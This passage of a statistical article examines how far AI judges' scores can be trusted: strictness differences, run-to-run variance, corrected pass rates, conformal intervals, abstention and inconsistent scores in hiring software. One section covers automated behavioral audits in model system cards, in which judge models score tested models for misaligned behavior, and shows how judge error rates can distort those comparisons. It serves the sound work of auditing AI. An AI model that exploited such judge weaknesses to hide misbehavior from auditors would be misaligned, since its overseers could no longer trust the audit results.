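### Thirty-three judges and 4,501 ratings

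Lyu and Thompson measured how far real AI judges depart from workers. They compared the scores of 33 judge configurations from six model families with 4,501 ratings from an existing survey, in which US workers rated AI responses to workplace tasks from occupations in which they reported experience.

For ordering, a judge gets one point for ranking two responses to the same task in the same order as the worker, half a point for a tie, and zero for the reverse order. Guessing would average 0.5. Twenty-five of the 33 configurations scored at least 0.60, and the best scored 0.658.

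A much simpler "bag-of-words" baseline, which used only weighted word counts from the response and no information about the task, scored 0.643. Unlike most of the judges, it had been trained on 36,649 other worker ratings. It may also have learned the vocabulary of particular models, since the same models wrote responses in both the training and test sets. Still, if word counts get this close to the best judge, a score of 0.65 is weak evidence that a judge has understood the work.

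The differences in level were much larger than the differences in ordering.

| Grader | Ordering score | Average difference from workers | Share scored 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on worker ratings, one response at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | about 90% |
| Same model, responses shown together with examples | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
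| GPT-OSS-120B, one response at a time | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Bag-of-words baseline | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| Workers | – | 0 | 61.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and the first Qwen judge rank responses equally well, but their average scores are 4.4 points apart on a nine-point scale. On average, 29 configurations scored below the workers and four scored above them, with a median difference of −1.18. Someone reporting what share of AI work is good enough to use could get almost any answer by changing the judge.

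A judge can accept too many responses even when its average score is close to the workers'. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points too high, but its acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points above the workers'. Suppose a worker scores five responses 4, 6, 6, 9 and 9, and a judge scores them 6, 7, 7, 7 and 7. Both average 6.8, but the worker accepts only the two 9s, while the judge accepts the four 7s. GPT-OSS-120B's scores were similarly bunched near the threshold, where a small shift in scores changes whether many responses are accepted.

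Lyu and Thompson also picked the judge with the best ordering score on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, where its acceptance share was wrong by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Picking the judge with the most accurate acceptance share instead reduced the error to 5.8 points and lowered the ordering score by only 0.018.

A judge can get better at ordering responses while its averages get worse. When the trained Qwen judge saw the responses together instead of one at a time, its correlation with individual worker ratings rose from 0.214 to 0.263, but its correlation with the workers' averages for whole occupations fell from 0.254 to 0.087. The judge had probably started to score the responses relative to each other, giving the best a high mark and the worst a low one however good the whole group was. The result held up on a second set of tasks and workers, with criteria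 fixed in advance, but only for this one trained model. The prompt also changed in several ways at once, so the grouping may not be the whole cause.

The audit's most important limit is that each response has only one worker rating, so when a judge and a worker disagree, the data can't show which is wrong. Random error in the workers' ratings should mostly cancel out over thousands of responses, so it can't produce an average difference of three points, but workers as a group could be too generous. The results by occupation are less reliable, because when the ratings for each occupation were split in half, the two halves barely agreed (0.093, where 1 is perfect). More than half of the configurations are variants of one small Qwen model, so the 33 judges are less varied than their number suggests. Statistical correction against human ratings can correct an overall share, but even after calibration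 the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings.

### Asking the same judge again

Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges score each response ten times at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time.

Lowering the temperature usually makes an AI judge's verdicts more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites two earlier studies, including *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Some variation can remain even at 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining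 variation probably comes from rounding in the arithmetic and the way the provider's computers group requests.

How much an AI judge's inconsistency matters depends on how its scores are used. In a small test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for one response grew from 0.07 to 1.01 points as the temperature rose, but its average scores still ranked the responses equally well. Inconsistency matters more when the scores being compared are close. In *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, the uncertainty from ten repeated gradings was about as large as the gap between neighboring models in the ranking. The researchers recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

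An AI judge can also be consistently inaccurate. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's average error in marking structured physics questions was about 0.11 of the available marks when the prompt included a correct solution and about 0.36 when it included a false one. In both cases, the error stayed about the same at every temperature tested.

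Repeated runs also don't show how the scores would change with another prompt or model. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much prompts, models and runs each contribute to the variance in scores. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates it on simulated scores for 120 written requests. Of a total variance of 1.475, real differences between the requests contribute 1.089, prompts and models that put the requests in different orders contribute 0.278, and variation between runs contributes 0.108.

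A check that only repeats the runs treats the effects of one prompt and one model as if they were facts about the requests:

$$\frac{1.089 + 0.278}{1.475} = 0.93$$

Anyone who wants a result that other reasonable prompts and models would reproduce has to count those effects as error:

$$\frac{1.089}{1.475} = 0.74$$

Running one configuration five times raises the value from 0.74 to only 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. These figures come from invented data, so they illustrate the method but not the typical size of the effects.

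### Strict judges and lenient judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real essays. Twelve judges each scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times on its scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences in strictness between the judges made up 16.7% of the variance, and differences between runs made up 7.8%. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between .47 and .56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would hardly have noticed the differences in strictness.

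The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody knows how strict those graders were, so it's uncertain which judges are too strict. But the 219-point range between the judges doesn't depend on the human scores. On a separate set of English essays, two trained people differed by at most 1% of the scale on average, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Comparing 11 judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, but on a measure that allows for this, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

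With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian scale, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from one of the stricter judges. A judge's strictness can also change when its provider releases a new version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so if a school switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams, its scores would fall sharply even if the students wrote just as well. If the record listed the scorer only as "Claude Sonnet", a later reader could not find the cause.

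Sunkavalli also expected strictness to distort the ranking of judges by their agreement with people, but found no reliable evidence that it did. The harm comes when someone treats the score as an amount.

Testing specialists often estimate strictness with a Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to nine language models that rated social media comments on ten questions, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. Thousands of people had already rated comments on the same questions. The model describes the choice between one grade and the grade below it:

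$$\log \frac{P(\text{grade } k)}{P(\text{grade } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how much hatefulness the question requires, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to move up to grade $k$. In this study, a severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful. If one rater's $\alpha$ is 1 higher than another's, the more severe rater's odds of picking the higher of two neighboring grades are about 2.7 times lower.

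All nine language models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Reversing the order of the ten questions made several of them less ready to do so. For GPT-OSS-120B, the reversal cut the odds of choosing the next grade up by almost half.

The Rasch model can also reveal grades that don't work. Each step up the scale should be harder than the last, so the values of $\tau_k$ should rise. They didn't on the question about violence, so at least one middle grade was never the most likely choice for any comment, however mild or hateful. The models still agreed well with each other on that question (0.758, where 1 is perfect), which shows that models can agree well even when a five-grade scale works as if it had fewer grades. People had similar trouble with the genocide question, and the collection's creators had reduced its five grades to two.

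If the data fit, a Rasch model places comments, questions and raters on one scale with equal units. This seems to solve the problem of unequal gaps between grades, but the model assumes that hatefulness is a quantity. A good fit is weak evidence for that assumption if someone merged grades to get the fit, for the reason Michell gave about discarded test questions.

### Five points or a hundred

Someone who wants finer scores might ask for them. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models score the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. If changing the scale changed only the units, like switching from inches to centimeters, each model's scores would match after conversion to a common range.

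For fairly objective tasks, such as judging how similar two sentences are, a model's scores on the three scales nearly matched. Agreement averaged about 0.94, where 1 means identical scores. For open-ended chatbot answers, the average was 0.74, and the weakest model's was 0.479. On tasks like these, asking for a score out of 100 can change the judgment itself, not just express it more finely.

Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on all three scales. Agreement between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The 0–5 scale did best overall, but the differences are small and the best scale varied by task (0–10 came first for chatbot answers), so Li and colleagues suggest checking each task separately. Everyone could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers and can't show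 whether six whole grades are better than 101. But it gives no reason to think that a 78 out of 100 records a judge's opinion more precisely than a 4 out of 5.

### Telling the judge to subtract a point

In peer review, changing the prompt can easily move an AI judge's average score. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rate each submitted paper from 1 to 10. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 papers from 2024 under ten prompts.

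| What the prompt contained | Average difference from reviewers | Average error per paper | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper and the review form | +1.460 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| Also reviewing guidelines, ethics guidance and advice to be selective | +0.199 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| Also past score patterns and an instruction to lower the first rating | +0.052 | 0.961 | 0.321 |

The advice to be selective, which included choosing the lower rating when undecided, brought the scores much closer to the reviewers' but did not improve the ranking much. The last prompt told the model to form a rating and then usually subtract about a point. Its average was almost exactly right but its ranking was worse, so the close average doesn't show that the model assessed the papers better.

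The reviewers' scores are an inconsistent standard for judging the model, since two people who reviewed the same paper differed by 1.397 points on average. Under the first prompt, the model differed from an individual reviewer by 1.831 points, which is worse, but not by a huge margin.

Correcting the overall average also leaves errors for particular kinds of papers. Qin and colleagues adjusted the scores of four models to match the average and spread of the reviewers' scores, but papers on learning theory still came out 0.36 to 0.62 points too low. In a separate comparison that adjusted for other features of the papers, all four models scored papers with long titles 0.7 to 0.9 points higher, relative to the reviewers, than papers with short titles. Longer titles may go with some real difference between papers, but an author who received a 6 would want to know about this difference in scoring.

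### When more than one grade is right

So far, the human score has been the target. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, question whether a single correct score always exists. A comment may be toxic from a stranger but harmless between friends, and the rater may not know which applies. The instructions may also define "toxic" too loosely to settle the case. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. It is more than disagreement between raters, since one careful person can find two grades equally reasonable.

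Most rating tasks still make people pick one grade, which loses information. Suppose 100 people judge two comments, and those who find both answers reasonable toss a coin to choose.

| What the 100 people think | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 65 | 50 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 35 | 20 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 30 |
| Recorded votes for "toxic" | 65 | 65 |

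A and B get identical votes, but if a moderator wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, 65 people support removing A and 80 support removing B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that you can't recover people's opinions from their votes unless the task offers a separate answer for every combination of answers a person might find reasonable, such as "maybe" for people who find both answers reasonable.

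Forcing raters to pick one answer can also lead people to choose the wrong judge. If people answer "toxic" when in doubt and a model answers "not toxic", they seem to disagree even though both would accept either answer. In a comparison of eight models on toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came second to last. When the researchers compared every answer that people and models would accept as reasonable, Mistral Small came first and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did 30% worse. Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting every reasonable answer and letting whoever uses the ratings decide how to treat the doubtful cases.

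The workers in Lyu and Thompson's data also had to choose one number. A worker torn between a 6 and a 7 was deciding, perhaps without much conviction, whether the response counted as acceptable. Such hesitation could explain some of the gap between the workers and GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores were bunched near the threshold. It is a much less plausible explanation for a judge that averages more than three points below the workers. If a record kept "6 or 7", a later reader would know the response was borderline, whereas a 7.3 makes it look like a clear pass.

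## Correcting a pass rate reported by an AI judge

A pass rate from an AI judge can be useful even if the judge makes mistakes, as long as someone has measured how often it passes incorrect answers and how often it fails correct ones. Medical screening tests have the same problem, since they miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for such tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges that mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

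### From 80.0% to 72.7%

The correction needs two numbers, which come from a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. An answer counts as good if people passed it. *Sensitivity*, written $q_1$, is the share of good answers that the judge passes. *Specificity*, written $q_0$, is the share of bad answers that it fails.

Call the true pass rate $\theta$. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the good answers and wrongly passes a share $1 - q_0$ of the bad ones, so its own pass rate is

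$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers. Its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.60, each estimated from 50 human-labeled answers. The corrected pass rate is $0.40 / 0.55$, or 72.7%. At that rate, about 727 answers are good and 273 are bad. The judge passes about 691 of the good answers and 109 of the bad ones, which adds up to the original 800 and means that about one in seven of its passes is a mistake.

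This judge would report a pass rate of 40% for a model that never produced a good answer and 95% for a model that always did. Reported rates therefore span only 55 points, and a true difference of 10 points between two models appears as 5.5. The two kinds of mistake cancel when a model's true rate is about 89%. The reported rate is too high for models below that point and too low for models above it.

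### Where the width comes from

If the judge were always right, 1,000 answers would give a 95% interval of 80.0% plus or minus 2.5 points. The interval for the corrected rate also has to allow for errors in the two estimates from human labels. With $n$ judged answers, $m_0$ labeled bad answers and $m_1$ labeled good ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

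| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 judged answers | 0.00016 | 16% |
| The 50 bad answers behind the specificity | 0.00036 | 35% |
| The 50 good answers behind the sensitivity | 0.00050 | 49% |

Dividing the sum by $0.55^2$ more than triples it. The resulting margin is 11.4 points, so the interval runs from about 61% to 84%. Lee and colleagues recommend a small-sample adjustment that moves it to about 62% to 87%. Both intervals include the judge's raw figure of 80%, so these labels aren't enough to show that it was too high.

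Judging more answers would barely narrow the margin, which would still be 10.4 points with an unlimited number of them. Increasing the human labels from 50 to 200 of each kind would reduce it to 6.9 points. A sensitivity of exactly 0.95 would mean that the judge passed 47.5 of the 50 good answers. If it passed 47, the corrected rate would be 74.1%, and if it passed 48, the rate would be 71.4%. One human label therefore changes the corrected rate by 2.7 points, about as much as the whole margin on the raw rate.

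The wide interval is more trustworthy. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true pass rates, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Their corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw figure almost never did, except at a few true rates.

The same method works for more than two grades, and it doesn't require deciding how far apart the grades are. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers in six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept", with a judge that favored the middle grades. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250, the judge's average count was 312, and the corrected count was 265. But six grades require a separate error rate for every way of mistaking one grade for another. With 200 labeled papers, of which only about ten were true strong accepts, the corrected counts varied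 much more from run to run than the raw ones.

### Error rates borrowed from another model

Human labels are the expensive part, and measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model reduces the number needed. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new model gives far more or far fewer good answers, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. In the example, if the judge instead recognized only 90% of the new model's good answers, the true pass rate would be 80.0%, and the "corrected" 72.7% would be less accurate than the raw figure.

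*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. An AI judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key determined which answers were actually correct. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a company might when comparing a new model with one it already uses. The table shows the results for biology. The estimates are medians from repeated resampling, so the listed differences don't exactly equal one estimate minus the other.

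| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

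Gemma was the better model, but the correction made it look 33 points worse than Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge had passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction assumed that the judge recognized both models' correct answers equally reliably, so it treated Gemma's rejected correct answers as wrong.

The denominator of the correction, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A low $J$ is a warning sign because the correction divides any mismatch in the borrowed error rates by $J$, which magnifies it. In biology, $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, and Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when the values are this low or this far apart.

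The correction can still be wrong even if it passes this check. In mathematics, the two values of $J$ were 0.52 and 0.40, a gap that chance could explain. The models were practically tied, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points, but the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. The check also requires much of the labeling that the correction was meant to avoid, because someone has to label answers from both models to find out whether labels for one model would have been enough.

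### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference begins with the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. People label a random sample of one model's answers, and the judge marks both that sample and a much larger batch. In the version Fiedler tested, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{batch}} - p_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the human pass rate in the sample and the other two terms are the judge's pass rates. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge follows the people. Suppose people pass 70 of 100 sampled answers, while the judge passes 78 of the same 100 and 80% of the larger batch. The batch seems to be slightly better than the sample, so the estimate should rise a little. For a judge with the error rates above, the best weight is about 0.68, which gives 71.4%. If the judge were useless, the weight would fall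 toward zero and leave the human pass rate as it was.

The usual variance formulas let us compare what 100 human labels can do in the original example. The last two rows assume that people label a random sample of the same model's answers.

| Use of the labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| None (raw pass rate, ignoring the judge's mistakes) | 2.5 points |
| Estimating the judge's error rates | 11.4 points |
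| Reporting the human pass rate without the judge | 8.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.1 points |

So someone evaluating only one model would do better to ignore this judge than to correct the pass rate it reports. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat human labels alone. For that, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, even in the most favorable case. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

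Prediction-powered inference did best overall in Fiedler's tests. In mathematics, it estimated the difference between the models at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9. In biology, it identified the better model but estimated the margin at three times its true size. Fiedler tried it with two judges and two amounts of labeling, and three of the four biology intervals missed the true difference. All four runs used the same split of labeled and unlabeled questions, so one unlucky sample may explain all three misses.

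The gain over human labels alone can be small. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) adapted the method at Amazon to estimate the share of the top four search results that were relevant. On a public dataset, 30 human-labeled queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 3,000 more queries reduced the error to 3.67, but with 60,000 it was 4.45 again. They then used 100 human-labeled queries and about 8,400 others to choose between the existing search system and two versions that rewrote customers' queries. A live test on limited traffic confirmed the choice.

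### Uncertainty about one verdict

A corrected pass rate describes a whole batch, while a decision record usually concerns one answer or one person. In the first example, about 109 of the 800 passes are mistakes, but the correction doesn't show which ones.

*Conformal prediction* puts an interval around a single score. In its simplest form, people rate 99 texts, and the differences between the judge's scores and the human scores are ranked from smallest to largest. If the 90th difference is 1.2 points, a new text that the judge scores 3.6 gets an interval from 2.4 to 4.8 for its human score. The judge's error on the new text is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires the new text to be like another random draw from the same pile. It doesn't require the judge to be accurate, but an inaccurate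 judge produces wide intervals.

The intervals are often very wide. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine conformal methods on scales from 1 to 5, where an interval can be at most 4 points wide. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one of the better methods gave average widths of 0.69 points for the factual consistency of summaries and 2.62 for their coherence. On one set of reasoning problems, another method's intervals averaged 3.91 points, so they ruled out almost no scores. Several methods fell well short of 90% coverage on the reasoning problems, probably because each set had only about 200 examples.

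The guarantee is an average over all texts. A method can meet a 90% guarantee while covering nearly all short summaries and far fewer long ones, and a person with an unusual text cannot tell whether coverage is high or low for texts like theirs.

Sheng and colleagues also round intervals to grades that people could have given, so that 2.2 to 3.9 can become 2 to 4. Recording "2, 3 or 4" requires no assumption about the size of the gaps between grades, although most of the calculations behind it do. They suggest the midpoint of the interval as a better single score. For the fluency of summaries, using the midpoint cut GPT-4o mini's average error from 1.98 points to 0.49, but raised its rank correlation with people only from 0.22 to 0.33, so the improvement was mostly in the level of the scores rather than their ranking. Keeping only the midpoint would again hide the range of plausible grades.

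In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a *probe*, a simple linear formula that predicts from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict is correct. They measured calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters, the gap on one set of correctness tasks was 0.131 when the judge stated its own confidence and 0.025 with the probe. On JudgeBench, a benchmark not used to train the probe, the gap was 0.145 with stated confidence and 0.077 with the probe.

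But on RewardBench the probe did worse (0.067, compared with 0.045). The questions there are easier, so a judge that is always confident is usually right, and the probe was too cautious. The probe's calibration depends on the mix of cases, and unlike a conformal interval it has no guarantee. It also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a judge over the internet usually don't have.

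### Judges that decline to answer

A judge can also withhold its verdict when it is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a method in which the user sets the highest acceptable error rate among the verdicts the judge does give. The judge then marks answers whose correctness is already known, and software looks for an uncertainty threshold that keeps the error rate within that limit. Suppose the judge gives 400 verdicts with uncertainty below some threshold, and 60 are wrong. The observed error rate is 15%, but it could be low by chance, so the software calculates an upper bound, about 18% at 95% confidence. This threshold would satisfy a limit of 20% but not one of 15%.

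If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. For one Qwen judge with a 20% error limit, searching raised the share of questions with a verdict from 7% to 82% on the NQ-Open benchmark. Stricter limits lead to far more abstentions. With a 5% limit, none of the four judges gave a verdict on more than about 1% of NQ-Open questions, and the highest share on the easier TriviaQA benchmark was 21%.

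The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same source as the old ones. Strictly speaking, it also applies only to a threshold fixed in advance, but the software picks the best of many. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter version that allows for this search, though in their main tests the average error stayed within the limit even without it. In those tests, another language model that could see the reference answers decided which answers were correct, so an "error" was a disagreement with that model.

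Abstention lets a judge record that there wasn't enough information to choose, an option missing from the eight grades behind a CVSS base score. Adding more judges is a weaker safeguard, because models with similar training can make the same mistake. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that the majority verdict of panels of 5 to 17 judges was wrong in 19% to 37% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They built a risk score from the judges' uncertainty, their disagreements and their sensitivity to changes such as swapping the order of the answers. On the MMLU benchmark, the error rate was 6.2% for the half of the questions with the lowest risk scores, compared with 23.0% overall. The score needs no human labels, but it only ranks cases for review and gives no upper bound on the errors that remain.

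### What stated confidence predicts

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what such a figure means. A model answered a question and rated its confidence, then later saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know".

Kumaran measured how well the rating predicted each outcome, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 46 combinations of models, tasks and prompts, the rating scored an average of 0.16 higher at predicting the model's later choice than at predicting whether the answer was right.

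Such a gap could appear even if the rating is only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence, its confidence will predict very well whether it answers. To test this explanation, Kumaran used the probabilities the model had assigned to the answer options. These predicted correctness better than the ratings did in the four models that answered without a reasoning step. After subtracting what the ratings shared with those probabilities, Kumaran found that the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (a median of 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). So the ratings also reflect something other than estimated correctness, which Kumaran describes as readiness to commit to an answer.

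The evidence is less clear for models that reason at length before answering. They showed the same gap, but option probabilities are a poorer measure of what these models know, and stated confidence was sometimes the better predictor of correctness. Kumaran studied models answering questions, so applying the result to AI judges is an extrapolation, but a plausible one because the Llama judge's stated confidence was so poorly calibrated. One model rated its confidence at 100 in more than 98% of its answers on a benchmark where no model without a reasoning step got half the questions right. A record that stores "confidence: 100" should at least show that the model supplied the number itself.

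### Whose labels count as correct

Except for the panel risk score, all the corrections and guarantees above measure the judge against labels that someone has declared correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. When careful people can reasonably choose different grades, the corrected rate depends on whose labels were used.

Suppose a second, stricter team labels answers in the first example. By its standard, the judge's sensitivity is 0.96 and its specificity is 0.50, so the corrected rate is $0.30 / 0.46$, or 65.2%, compared with 72.7% from the first team's labels. More labels from both teams would narrow the two intervals, but the estimates would still differ because the teams disagree about what a good answer is. Someone has to choose between the two standards, and a later reader can dispute that choice if the record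 names the team and includes its instructions.

### An audit score in a system card

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Some of the scores in them come from AI judges. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior" compared with an Opus model, on a test called the automated behavioral audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method as Anthropic used it for the earlier Mythos Preview, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, one AI model sets up a situation and plays the other participants, and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behavior on roughly 30 dimensions.

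A reader who wants to know whether a slight regression is a change in the model should look for four things in the card.

| Item | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact version | A new version can be stricter, so scores from two versions may not be comparable |
| The judge's error rates for each model | A judge can make more mistakes about one model than another, as Mistral Large did |
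| A comparison with human labels | Error rates mean little unless the reader knows who labeled the sessions, how many, and by what standard |
| An interval, and what it covers | An interval that reflects only the number of sessions leaves out the judge's mistakes |

The judge's error rates matter most when bad behavior is rare. In a simpler, hypothetical audit with yes-or-no verdicts, a model misbehaves in 1% of 2,300 sessions. The judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, so it flags about 66 sessions, of which about 45 are false alarms. If a second model behaves equally well but its style raises the false-alarm rate to 3%, the judge flags about 89 sessions, and that model looks a third worse. Reliably distinguishing a 2% false-alarm rate from a 3% rate would take several thousand human-checked sessions for each model.

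Ranking models requires the same information. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various measures. The scores support that conclusion only if the judge was about equally accurate for all four models or someone corrected for the differences.

The Mythos 5.1 card also describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A version without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the people being influenced were simulated.

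## Match scores in hiring software

Hiring software scores applicants, and recruiters may never read an application with a low score. *Humanless Resources*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in July 2026, describes a test of whether two products would give the same application the same score twice. The group ran the test in January and February. One product, Manatal, tracks applicants for employers and adds public social media data to their profiles. The other, Talenteria, automates tasks such as CV screening and video interviews, partly with OpenAI's models. Both give each applicant a match score, as a percentage on Manatal and as a number out of 10 on Talenteria.

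### Ten copies of one CV

The researchers opened free trial accounts as an employer and posted ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, using their group's past job descriptions. Two staff members played the applicants, one for each job. Each wrote a plain CV listing education and work experience and sent one copy to each of the ten listings, since real people usually apply for a job once. They then sent all ten copies to a single listing.

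Finally, the researchers repeated the first round with CVs written by ChatGPT. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), they gave ChatGPT the applicant's previous jobs and the entire job listing.

| Platform and job | Applicant's own CV | ChatGPT's CV |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer | 5.5 to 7.23 | Scores up to 0.44 apart |
| Talenteria, technologist | 1.9 to 3.3 | 4.57, with one 4.4 |
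| Manatal, technologist | 28% for eight of the ten copies | Scores included 55% and 78% |

AI judges often give different scores from run to run, so some variation was likely. But Talenteria showed scores to two decimal places, and the legal officer's scores differed by 1.73 points, 173 times the smallest step on that scale.

The spread matters most near a threshold. In a second phase, the researchers set Talenteria to reject applicants who scored below 6, send those from 6 to 9 to interview, and put higher scorers in an "offer" folder. Two of the ten legal officer copies scored below 6, so these rules would have rejected the same CV twice and sent it to interview eight times. The researchers chose the threshold themselves, and a threshold of 5 or 8 would not have split the scores from the first phase. Ten copies are also too few to estimate precisely how often this CV would be rejected.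 If the runs are independent, two rejections in ten are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The software didn't follow the rules consistently. It sent seven of the legal officer copies to interview and left three unsorted, including one that scored 7 as well as the two that scored below 6. All ten technologist copies scored below 6, but it rejected only two. Both scored 2.83, as did other copies it didn't reject.

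Privacy International suspects a technical fault. The new listings in the second phase also included questions that could disqualify an applicant, and the annex lists different answers to the same question. For example, the answer to a question about office software was "Yeah" on one legal officer copy and "Not Microsoft Office, but yes other types" on another. Because the copies were no longer quite identical, the spread in the first phase is better evidence.

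That evidence comes from two people's CVs, two jobs and two trial accounts. It shows that the CV and the job description alone don't determine the score, but it can't show how large the spread usually is, or whether it is larger for some groups of applicants than for others.

### Why ChatGPT's CV scored higher

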